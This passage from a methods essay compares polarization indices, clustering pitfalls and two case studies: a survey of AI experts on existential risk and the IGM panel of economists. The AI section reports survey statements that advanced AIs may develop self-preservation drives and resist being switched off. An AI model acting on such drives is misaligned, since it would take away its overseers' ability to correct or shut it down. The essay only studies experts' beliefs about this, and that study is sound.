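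The first three indices put the researchers below an even spread. At α = 1.6, the same answers put them very slightly above it, because the 30% who want somewhat slower progress are a larger group than any in the even spread.

### Minimal effort to consensus

In the same June 2026 paper, Aranda and colleagues propose to measure polarization by how hard it would be to bring everyone to a single position. For each possible meeting point y, they add up the effort that all the groups would need to reach it, and then choose the point that requires the least:

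minimal effort = the smallest possible value, over all y, of Σ pᵢ^α × |xᵢ − y|^β

As in Esteban and Ray's index, a higher α gives more weight to large groups. The two values of α are not directly comparable, because Esteban and Ray add 1 to theirs. A higher β makes long moves count more relative to short ones.

When both parameters are 1, the effort is the number of people multiplied by the distance they move, and the best meeting point is the median. Suppose 20 people are at 0, 30 are at 0.8 and 50 are at 1. The best meeting point is 0.8. The first group's effort is 20 × 0.8 = 16 and the last group's is 50 × 0.2 = 10, so the total is 26. With α = 1 and β = 2, the best meeting point is the mean, and the effort is proportional to the variance.

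A new extremist can make a population more or less polarized, depending on α. In another of the paper's examples, 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 are at 0.75, and one of the 60 moves to 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, the minimal effort rises from 6.00 to 6.16 because someone has moved further from the rest. With α = 2 and β = 2, it falls from 276.9 to 274.2 because the large group has lost a member and a group of one has almost no weight. In this second case, the effort rises above 276.9 only if more than about 17 of the 60 move.

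Both results are reasonable, because they answer different questions. The extremist should raise a score that measures how far apart people are, but one defection may well lower a score that measures how strongly two blocs oppose each other. An analyst chooses between these questions by choosing α, and the data don't determine which choice is right.

### Sixty researchers score fifteen histograms

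One way to choose between indices is to ask people who study polarization. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, invited 294 researchers who had published on the subject. Sixty took part, 47 of them political scientists. Each participant saw 15 invented histograms of 100 opinions on a five-point scale and scored each from 0 (not at all polarized) to 100 (completely polarized). Koudenburg and colleagues dropped two participants who seemed to have misunderstood the scale.

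They also checked whether the remaining 58 fell into schools of thought that scored the histograms differently, but found no clear groups. Of the 44 participants who described how they judged the histograms or defined polarization, 77% mentioned clustering into groups, 43% extreme positions, 39% distance and only 16% balance between the sides.

Koudenburg and colleagues then fitted a new index to the average scores. It counts pairs of people on opposite sides of the neutral answer:

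P = 1.07 × (% of pairs answering 2 and 4) + 1.35 × (% answering 1 and 4, or 2 and 5) + 1.98 × (% answering 1 and 5)

Pairs of people on the same side and pairs in which one person is neutral get no weight. Two of the histograms show the effect.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Standard deviation | Fitted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram 2 | 40 | 11 | 28 | 19 | 2 | 1.23 | 29 |
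| Histogram 8 | 7 | 38 | 8 | 37 | 10 | 1.19 | 51 |

The two have nearly the same standard deviation, but the second has a group on each side of the neutral answer and scores much higher. For the AI researchers' views on pace, with "current speed" as the neutral answer, the index is 34 out of 100, compared with 46 for an even spread. People who study polarization would probably call this a mild division.

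Such clear differences from the standard deviation may be less common outside a set of test histograms. In *A Polarized Discourse*, participants in three studies estimated how opinions were distributed among Australians. The correlation between the fitted index and the standard deviation of their estimates was about 0.88 in each study.

Two studies have tested the older indices against the experts' scores, and a different index did best in each. Koudenburg and colleagues measured how far each index was from the experts' average scores, in points out of 100. Aranda and colleagues compared only the rankings, using Kendall's tau.

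| Index | Typical error, 2021 | Rank correlation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort, α = 2 and β = 1.15 | – | 0.89 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 14.8 points | 0.89 |
| Minimal effort, α = 1 and β = 1 | – | 0.77 |
| Van der Eijk's polarization | 11.4 points | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 25.9 points | 0.52 |

Fifteen histograms make 105 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.89 means the index and the experts put about 6 of those pairs in opposite orders. The number rises to about 17 pairs for a correlation of 0.67 and about 25 for 0.52.

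Van der Eijk's index came closer to the experts' scores than Esteban and Ray's did, but its ranking of the histograms matched theirs less well. This is probably mainly because Esteban and Ray's index has no natural maximum of 100. The 2021 comparison used its raw scores, which ran from 61 to 190 at α = 0, so much of the error came from the units. Rankings don't depend on units, so the 2026 comparison is fairer to Esteban and Ray's index. The size of the error still matters to someone who wants to report that a population scores 40 out of 100.

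The two versions of Esteban and Ray's index differ more from each other than either does from van der Eijk's. A paper that reports an Esteban–Ray score without α therefore omits something as important as the name of the index. The version with α = 1.6 may perform poorly because of the weight it gives to large groups, which makes a nine-to-one split look almost as polarized as a five-to-five split.

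### Matching the experts is not proof of validity

The correlation of 0.89 for minimal effort is partly due to tuning. Aranda and colleagues searched exhaustively for the parameter values that best reproduced the experts' ranking of these same 15 histograms, and they say that the choice of 2 and 1.15 still needs a theoretical justification. The simplest version, with both parameters set to 1, had a correlation of 0.77, which is a better guide to how the idea performs without tuning. Van der Eijk's index has no parameters to tune.

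Koudenburg and colleagues guarded against this problem by leaving out each histogram in turn, refitting their index to the other 14 and predicting the missing score. The typical error rose from 7.6 points to 9.6, which is still lower than van der Eijk's 11.4. But the same experts supplied all the scores, so the check doesn't show how well the index would match a different group's scores.

The experts' judgments were also partly shaped by their instructions. Before the experts started, Koudenburg and colleagues showed them two unanimous histograms labelled 0 and one with half the answers at each end labelled 100, and told them to treat polarization as the degree of division. This ruled out another established meaning of the word, in which a whole group moves towards one extreme. The instructions were a reasonable way to make the scores comparable, but the experts' agreement about the ends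 of the scale is not evidence, because they had been told what those ends were.

The intuitions may also be wrong, or right only for some purposes. Koudenburg and colleagues want an index that can predict when conflict will arise, but neither paper tests this by checking whether high scores precede conflict. Some of the experts mentioned other factors that a histogram of opinions cannot show, such as how strongly people hold their views and how important the subject is to them.

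An index fitted to these intuitions can also fail in cases that the histograms didn't cover. Aranda and colleagues point out that the fitted index is zero, meaning no polarization, whenever one side of the scale is empty. For example, it is zero if 10% of people are neutral, 40% agree and 50% strongly agree, or if half are neutral and half strongly agree. That may be acceptable for a political issue with two sides, but the probability of human extinction has no neutral answer. Experts who put it at 0.1% and 40% disagree enormously, although both think survival is more likely.

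A disagreement rule for medical panels would need yet another test, because the panel's verdict has to be sound. The rule is useful if it picks out the treatments on which a second panel or a later trial would be likely to reach a different conclusion. Political scientists' opinions about histograms have little bearing on whether it does.

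## A survey of 111 AI experts: finding camps by clustering

Clustering methods can look for camps across several questions at once, whereas peak tests and disagreement indices deal with one question at a time. Clustering groups experts using only their answers. In the study of "skeptics" and "concerned" forecasters, by contrast, the organisers chose the two groups in advance.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and reported two viewpoints: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. (P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field identified these viewpoints by looking at which beliefs went together, without sorting the experts into groups, so the survey can't show whether the experts form two camps or how large the camps would be.

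### The survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 100 were PhD students in machine learning. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

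Respondents said how familiar they were with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and when they would like artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be built. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Five of them define the two viewpoints:

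| Statement | Viewpoint | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
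| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The abstract gives 78% for the last statement, which is the survey's most quoted result. Another much-quoted figure is wrong. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, since 63% had either never heard of it or *only* heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it.

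Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But less than a quarter of the sample knew the concept that well, so the 15% is probably three or four people. It could also be that worrying about AI leads people to read about safety. Some of the difference may also reflect what people specialise in, since those who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI is too far away to worry about.

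### Clusters of statements

To find the viewpoints, Field calculated the correlation between every pair of statements, and between each statement and how soon people wanted AGI. A diagram links two items if their correlation is at least 0.25 in size and statistically significant at the 5% level. People who agreed with one of the three tool statements tended to agree with the other two, and the same was true of the two agent statements.

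This procedure does not assign people to viewpoints, and many respondents would be hard to assign. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but one belongs to the tool viewpoint and the other to the agent viewpoint.

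Later authors have made the result sound more definite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Field as identifying "two polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and one with a high one, but Field's paper reports no p(doom) estimates for either viewpoint.

### Three ways to sort people into groups

K-means is the simplest method for clustering people. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and places k centres among the answers. The algorithm assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. This reduces the total squared distance between people and their centres.

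Suppose six experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 70%. With two groups, k-means separates the experts at 50% and 70% from the other four. On the log-odds scale, the best division separates the experts at 0.1% and 1% from the rest. The result can also depend on where the centres start. Some starting points on that scale leave the expert at 5% in the lower group, a slightly worse solution that the algorithm can't improve. Analysts therefore try many starting points and keep the best result.

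In a mixture model, each group has its own size and its own curve of answers. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, rather than assigning them to just one. The usual algorithm alternates between calculating these probabilities and refitting the curves.

The two-camp curve that roughly matched the 2023 survey of AI researchers is a mixture model, with a large sceptical camp and a smaller worried one. Under this model, someone who answers 10% has a 6% chance of belonging to the worried camp. At 20% the chance is 47%, and at 50% it is over 99%. So even if the camps were real, you couldn't tell which one a person who answered 20% belonged to from that answer alone.

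Latent class analysis is a mixture model for questions with a few fixed answers. Each class has its own probability of giving each answer, and the model assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a class. The classes must therefore explain all the correlation between questions. (Latent profile analysis is a version for answers on a continuous scale.)

For example, suppose half of a population belongs to a tool class and half to an agent class. In the tool class, 70% think the risks are overstated and 60% think we can always turn AIs off. In the agent class, the shares are 20% and 10%. The probability of agreeing with the first statement but not the second is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 in the tool class and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in the agent class. A person who answers this way therefore has a 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 61%, probability of belonging to the tool class.

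Such doubtful cases matter when an analyst wants to know who belongs to which class. Putting everyone in their most likely class and then comparing the classes would treat a 61% probability as a certainty. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) is a latent class analysis of how comfortable PhD researchers are with using AI for five research tasks. It avoids this problem by estimating the classes and the effects of academic background on class membership in a single model.

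### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group always lets a model fit the data at least as well, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. For mixture models and latent class analysis, the most common rule is to choose the number of groups with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of people) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the observed answers are under the model, and the first term penalises complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces ln(number of people) with 2, which makes the penalty smaller for samples of more than seven people.

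The gap statistic is a common way to choose the number of groups in k-means. It compares how much the squared distances shrink as groups are added with how much they would shrink if the data were evenly scattered. For evenly scattered answers to one question, going from one group to two reduces the total squared distance by 75%. If the reduction in the real data is clearly larger than that, the gap statistic favours two groups over one.

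The analyst can also test whether the clusters are stable by repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents, clustering each sample, and checking whether the same people end up together. If they don't, the groups are probably an accident of who answered the survey.

### False groups in a skewed population

The main objection to clustering is that it can find groups that don't exist. With k set to 2, k-means always returns two groups. A mixture model can in principle find just one, but only if its curves match the shape of the data. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed in 2003 that a mixture model can fit better with several groups even when the data come from a single population that does not follow a bell curve.

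K-means, when set to find two groups, will split even a population with no camps. If everyone's answers followed the sceptics' part of the two-camp curve, an exponential distribution with an average of 5%, k-means would split them at 8%. About 80% of people would fall in a "sceptical" group that averages 3%, and 20% in a "worried" group that averages 13%. The difference between the groups would account for 65% of the total variance.

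The table gives the approximate BIC that three models would have, on average, for 100 people from this population.

| Model | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 2 | 615 |
| Two bell curves | 5 | 596 or lower |
| One exponential curve | 1 | 526 |

The figure of 596 comes from giving the two bell curves the sizes, means and standard deviations of the k-means groups. The best-fitting pair would fit at least as well, so an analyst who considered only bell curves would conclude there are two classes. One bell curve fits badly because it is symmetrical, and the second improves the fit by covering the long tail. The exponential curve fits best, without a second class.

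A larger sample makes the mistake more likely. The second bell curve lowers the BIC by at least 0.33 points per person, before the penalty for its three extra parameters. That penalty is 3 × ln(number of people), which grows slowly, from 14 points for 100 people to 24 for 3,000. With about 35 people or more, the model with the false second class has the lower BIC on average.

The gap statistic does better here because it would correctly keep one group. A second group removes 65% of the squared distance, less than the 75% it would remove from evenly scattered data. But the gap statistic would also put a single extreme outlier in a separate group. A stability check would not rule out the false split, because nearly every large sample from this population would split near 8%.

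Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, measured how often this happens. They simulated people from one population, each measured five times, and fitted models with one and two classes. The table shows how often the BIC wrongly selected two classes. A skew-t curve is a bell curve that can be lopsided and have heavy tails.

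| People per sample | Bell curves, no skew | Bell curves, skewness 1 | Bell curves, skewness 1.6 | Skew-t curves, any of these data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% | 0% |

The AIC was worse. With bell curves, it wrongly chose two classes in at least 72% of samples, even when the data had no skew.

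The single-peaked curve that roughly fits the 2023 extinction answers has a skewness of 1.65, close to that of the most skewed of these simulations. Fitting a standard mixture model to the 1,321 answers would very probably produce at least two classes, whether or not the researchers form camps.

Extra classes are not always a mistake. As Guerra-Peña and colleagues explain, analysts also use mixture models just to approximate an oddly shaped distribution, and then the classes need not correspond to real groups. The problem is that analysts use the same statistics to choose the number of classes whether they are approximating a distribution or looking for real groups. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) observe that researchers often want to interpret such classes as literal subpopulations.

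### Checks against false groups

An analyst can check the result against a one-group null model by fitting a single curve to the answers, drawing many artificial samples from it, and fitting models with one and two groups to each sample. If the second group improves the fit to the real data much more than it does in the artificial samples, one group is not enough. But the test can mislead if the single curve has the wrong shape. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues used a bell curve, the test found a false second group in at most 4% of samples of up to 200 people, but in 94% to 100% of samples of 3,200 people with skewed data.

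A more direct remedy is to allow skewed curves, which eliminated the BIC's false positives in the simulations. Those simulations didn't test whether skewed curves also make the BIC miss real groups, but studies of real data suggest that they don't always reduce the number of groups to one. In *Differential models of twin correlations in skew for body-mass index (BMI)*, one skewed class fitted much better than one bell curve, but two skewed classes fitted better still, for both men and women. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues analysed the reading scores of 3,856 children, the BIC was lowest with five classes for bell curves, four for skew-t curves and six for a simpler kind of skewed curve. That six-class model had the lowest BIC of all.

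Changing the scale can also reveal groups that depend on the scale used. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* refitted its models of body-mass index after taking logarithms. The largest class followed nearly the same path as before, but its share of the sample fell from 88% to 75%, and some of the smaller classes changed. When experts estimate a small risk, groups that appear only in percentage points or only in log-odds would need a good explanation.

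Answers that pile up at one end of a scale can also produce a false class. In a study of cannabis use, *Psychosocial distress is a stronger correlate of psychiatric symptom burden*, the BIC strongly favoured two classes for a measure of antisocial traits. The researchers rejected the second class because they thought the measure's minimum score of 50 had created it. The many answers of 0% in surveys of extinction risk could have the same effect.

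Finally, the analyst can look for the same groups in a second sample. This guards against groups that arise by chance in a small sample, but not against groups caused by skew, which would reappear in every sample. Better evidence would be a difference between the groups on a question that was not used to form them. Real groups may also differ in ways that a single scale from sceptical to worried would not predict.

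### How far Field's two viewpoints pass

When a survey has several questions, a null model with one latent class assumes that the answers are unrelated, which is rarely true of opinions on the same subject. Rejecting it shows only that the answers are correlated. A fairer null model to test two camps against is a single population whose members range continuously from relaxed to alarmed about AI.

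Correlations alone can't distinguish these possibilities. If two equal camps have averages 1.4 within-camp standard deviations apart on every statement, and answers within each camp are unrelated, the correlation between any two statements is 0.7²/(1 + 0.7²), or 0.33. The correlation is also 0.33 if there are no camps and a single continuous attitude accounts for a third of the variance in each answer. The strongest correlations in Field's survey are about this size, at least among the statements whose exact figures the appendix shows.

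Those correlations fit a single scale quite well. The statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about correlated positively with all three tool statements (0.22 to 0.33) and negatively with both agent statements (−0.24 and −0.29), as we would expect if the tool and agent statements measured opposite ends of one attitude. In that case, reversing the scores of the agent statements would merge the two clusters into one.

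The sample is another problem. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which implies that only seven of them rated the statements, and the p-values imply about 80 raters in all. Safety researchers were much less likely than others to think AGI too far away or the risks overstated. This difference would produce a correlation of about 0.10 between the two statements even if everyone else's answers were unrelated. The published correlation is 0.33, so these seven people, mostly recruited through one fellowship, could account for nearly a third of it. Repeating the analysis without them would be an easy way to check this.

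About 80 people are also too few for a full latent class analysis of nine statements with five possible answers each. Each class would need 36 parameters, so a model with two classes would have 73, nearly one per person. Reducing each rating to "agree" or "don't agree" would cut the total to 19, but would lose the difference between mild and strong opinions.

Field offers more evidence for separate worldviews. After rating the statements, participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and rated the statements again. Their ratings barely changed, which Field takes as a sign that the worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Stable ratings also may not indicate separate worldviews, because people spread evenly along a single scale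 might be just as hard to persuade with one short text.

The survey supports the claim that experts' beliefs about how controllable AI is and how serious the risk is tend to go together. It hasn't passed the checks for camps, mostly because nobody has published the analysis of individual answers that the checks require.

### Other groupings of AI experts

No replication of Field's two viewpoints seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest thing to a test is a 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, who applied latent profile analysis to 2,352 AI scientists' views of the technology's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, along with those of a comparison survey of the public:

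| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw a lot of both benefit and risk. If the field consisted of optimists and pessimists, we would expect one large group that saw mainly benefits and another that saw mainly risks. The finding agrees with the 2023 survey, in which most researchers gave some probability to both extremes. It doesn't directly contradict Field, because a person can expect high risks and high benefits from either a tool or an agent.

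The number of groups is less certain than their broad pattern. The indifferent group contains only about five scientists, too few for the scientists' answers alone to establish it as a separate class.

Studies of the American public show how much such groups can vary. *Whose AI?*, an earlier analysis of 2,700 people by Bao, Krause and colleagues, also found five groups, but only 7.5% of people were "ambiguous", compared with 45.9% in the later survey. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four groups among 5,255 adults. Groups with similar names can also hold different views. The "AI Ambivalent" group in *Latent Profiles* had the lowest concern about AI, whereas the "ambivalent" group in *Whose AI?* saw high risks. The surveys took place in different years and probably asked different questions, so they are not strict replications.

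The four-group study offers some evidence that its groups differ in more than their position on a single scale. The "Extreme Alarm" group had the greatest concern and distrust but only an intermediate opinion of AI driving, while the "Moderate Skeptics" were highly sceptical of it. However, the group least concerned about AI also thought driving problems in their community were least severe. Some of the differences between groups may therefore reflect how readily people worry, or how they use rating scales in general.

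Researchers can also group arguments instead of people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show with many scientists and technologists among its guests. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% of those about AI's effect on jobs and 26% of those about its effect on human relationships.

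The arguments overlap with Field's statements. In one comparison, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed that extinction was unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures, which is close to the question of whether we can always turn AIs off. Across the debate on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that disagreement came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and less from values.

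These 209 conclusions are far more divided than the survey answers, but a single guest could contribute several of them. The podcast's host also probably invites people with strong opinions. The shortage of neutral conclusions is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers in general have split into two camps.

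## American economists: do the same people disagree on everything?

Experts can split evenly on every question without forming camps, as long as the people on each side change from question to question. Suppose 100 experts split 50 to 50 on each of four yes-or-no questions. If the same 50 people say yes every time, there are two camps. If each question divides the experts independently of the others, only about one in eight will give the same answer all four times, and there are no camps. Each question taken alone would show the same 50-50 split in both cases.

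Alignment is the extent to which a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to others. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, distinguish it from consensus, which is agreement on individual questions, and from polarization, by which they mean two groups with few people in between. A profession can agree on most questions and be aligned on the rest, and it can be aligned without being polarized.

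Economists are a useful test case because members of one panel have answered policy questions under their own names since 2011. Two teams have analysed the answers and reached opposite conclusions.

### Principal components

The simplest measure of alignment is the correlation between the answers to two questions. But 80 questions form 3,160 pairs, so analysts often summarize the correlations with principal components analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of a person's answers, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between people. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

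The variance of a component is called its eigenvalue. If the analyst first rescales every answer to have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of questions, K. When every pair of questions has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For the four questions above, the share is 100% if the same people agree with each other on every question and 25% if the questions are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions, it is 48%.

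In a small panel, some alignment appears by chance. With 40 people and 100 unrelated questions, the first component would typically account for about 6% of the variance, rather than the 1% expected in a very large panel. A permutation test allows for this. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question among the respondents, which keeps every histogram but removes any real alignment, and checks how often the shuffled data produce a first component at least as large as the one in the real data.

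### Cultural consensus theory

Cultural consensus theory starts from the opposite possibility, that one answer key fits everyone. Anthropologists developed it because they often don't know the correct answers to their own questions, such as which diseases a community regards as contagious. In Romney, Weller and Batchelder's *Culture as Consensus* (1986), the model assumes that there is a single key, that people answer independently, and that person i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers and guesses the rest. On a true-or-false question, two people then give the same answer with probability

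DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2

Two people answering a question with two possible answers match whenever both know the correct one. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. With three or more people, how often each pair matches is enough to estimate how much each person knows. Giving more weight to the answers of those who know more then yields the answer key.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who took a general knowledge test. The method's estimates of how much each student knew had a correlation of 0.93 with estimates based on their actual scores, and it found the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong, because it detects shared beliefs whether or not they are true.

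To check that there is only one answer key, the analyst applies factor analysis, a close relative of principal components, to the matches between people's answers. The first factor should be positive for everyone, and its eigenvalue should be several times the second. Later users commonly require a ratio of at least three to one, and the students' ratio was about five to one. When 24 people in Guatemala classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. When 23 of them said whether the same diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the shares were 23% and 20%, and the first factor was negative for 11 people. Romney and colleagues concluded that the group had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

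A large first eigenvalue has opposite meanings in the two methods. Principal components analysis, as used here, compares questions, so a large first component means many questions divide people in the same way. Cultural consensus theory compares people, so a large first factor means people give the same answers.

The three-to-one rule can also miss camps. Suppose two equal camps have opposite answer keys for a share q of the questions and the same key for the rest. Under the model, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues is (1 − q)/q. If the camps oppose each other on a quarter of the questions, the ratio is three, which meets the rule's threshold for a single culture. Adding questions that everyone finds easy can therefore hide a division. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes an alternative to the ratio, but any measure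 of overall agreement depends on which questions the survey includes.

### Gordon and Dahl's 41 economists

The University of Chicago's business school set up the IGM Economic Experts Panel, named after its Initiative on Global Markets, in 2011. (The Clark Center now polls over 80 American and European economists, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*.) *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analyses the first 80 questions, which ran until October 2012. The 41 panelists came from seven leading departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They rated their agreement with policy statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and their confidence from 1 to 10.

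Only 6% of the answers went against the panel's consensus, and on 32 questions none did. About another 25% were "uncertain" or "no opinion". Gordon and Dahl define consensus generously. When 54% of the panel disagreed with a statement about the Federal Reserve's policies and 41% were uncertain, they counted it as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. The panel divided most evenly over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports, with about a third agreeing, a third disagreeing and a third unsure.

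Panelists agreed more when there was more research. On questions with a large academic literature, the rate of uncertainty was 23 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the rate of opposition was 7 points lower. (The paper's text gives 25 and 8 points, but its table lists those figures for questions that undergraduate price theory can answer.) Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves.

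Personal characteristics mattered little. Men were 8 percentage points less likely than women to be uncertain, but the other differences by gender, age, expertise and experience working in Washington were jointly insignificant (p = 0.73).

Gordon and Dahl looked for opposed schools in three ways:

- **Pairs of panelists.** They calculated how far each of the 820 pairs departed from the panel's typical answers in the same direction. The average correlation was 0.083. It was only 0.008 higher for two people in the same department, and also for two with PhDs from the same university. Neither difference was significant. Sharing a field of expertise raised it by 0.038, which was.
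- **Clustering.** Several methods found no camps of roughly equal size, only weak signs that three or four individuals differed from the rest and from each other.
- **"Chicago price theory" answers.** For questions about redistribution or market failure, they labelled one answer as typical of Chicago's free-market approach. If there were two schools, some people would give this answer consistently and others would consistently avoid it. The variation between panelists was no greater than chance would produce (p = 0.70).

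They concluded that the panel had idiosyncratic dissenters but no camps. They thought the media reinforced the impression of a divided profession by staging debates between economists with polarized views.

The panel also publishes results weighted by confidence, but Gordon and Dahl instead studied what predicted confidence and used it as a control. Confidence averaged 6.1 and was about 1.1 points higher on questions with a large literature. It was also 1.5 points higher for panelists with a PhD from Chicago than for those with one from Berkeley, so weighting by confidence would give graduates of some schools more influence whether or not they are more accurate. Using later data from the panel, Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023) found in *Are economists overconfident?* that economists with ideologically consistent views were more certain than their colleagues, but only on topics close to the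 divide between free markets and state intervention. Confidence weights would therefore tend to amplify ideology on the questions it affects most.

### Criticism and reanalysis

Critics object to the choice of both panelists and questions. The Bet On It blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects to treating 41 chosen people as representative of the profession, and cites a survey in which only 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Van Gunten and colleagues point out that the panel includes no economists from outside the mainstream and that many questions are "softballs", such as whether refusing vaccines imposes costs on others. In their view, such a survey can't measure a profession's absolute level of consensus, because the result depends on how many controversial questions the survey includes.

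The economist Justin Wolfers, who discussed the paper at a conference, rated each panelist's ideology from 0 to 10 and found that the ratings were related to some politically charged answers. He said the ratings were "purely subjective" and drew on newspaper articles, government jobs and, in one case, a tie-dye shirt, according to Bet On It's *Wolfers on Economists' Ideological Divide*. This evidence is partly circular, because the articles may have expressed the same opinions as the survey answers.

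The reanalysis by Van Gunten and colleagues avoids this problem by deriving each person's position from the answers alone. It covers 47 panelists and nearly 200 questions up to May 2016, in two overlapping waves. The first component accounted for 10% to 12% of the variance, more than in any of 1,000 random shufflings in either wave. For the 31 people in both waves, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85. Panelists who thought the 2009 fiscal stimulus was worth its cost also tended to favour a higher minimum wage and to doubt the benefits of school vouchers.

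Political affiliation accounted for 19% of the variation in panelists' scores, and adding their current department raised this to 43%. Faculty at Chicago, Stanford and Yale were more favourable to free markets than those at Berkeley, Harvard, MIT and Princeton. Where panelists had trained made no clear difference, which suggests that departments hire like-minded people rather than change their students' views. The result for political affiliation is less certain because only five panelists had conservative affiliations.

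Gordon and Dahl could have missed this pattern for several reasons. Clustering detects groups separated by gaps, but Van Gunten and colleagues found a sizable middle group. Comparing people in the same department with everyone else also blurs a divide between groups of departments, because it treats a Harvard economist and an MIT economist as an unlike pair even if their departments are in the same group. The result for "Chicago price theory" answers is harder to explain, but Gordon and Dahl had fewer than half as many questions. Five of the ten questions with the most weight in the first wave of the reanalysis date from after their data ended.

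The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The panel agreed on most questions, and when its members disagreed, the same people tended to side with each other, but neither study found two separate camps.

### Larger samples of economists

In *Mapping Economists’ Belief Spaces Using Survey Data*, Van Gunten repeated the analysis on random samples of American Economic Association members. Fewer than a third of those invited responded. The table shows how much the result depends on the questions asked.

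| Survey | Questions | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| IGM panel, 2011–2016 | nearly 200, on many topics | 10–12% |
| Association members, 2000 and 2011 | 33, on economic policy | 31–33% |
| The same members | the 10 most ideological of the 33 | 58–61% |
| A separate survey of economists | chosen to test free-market beliefs | 49% |

An average correlation of about 0.3 between questions would produce a share of 31% for 33 questions. The questions with the most weight were about government spending, environmental regulation, inequality and the minimum wage. Questions that divided economists along this line also tended to divide delegates to the 2000 Republican and Democratic conventions, with a correlation of about 0.8.

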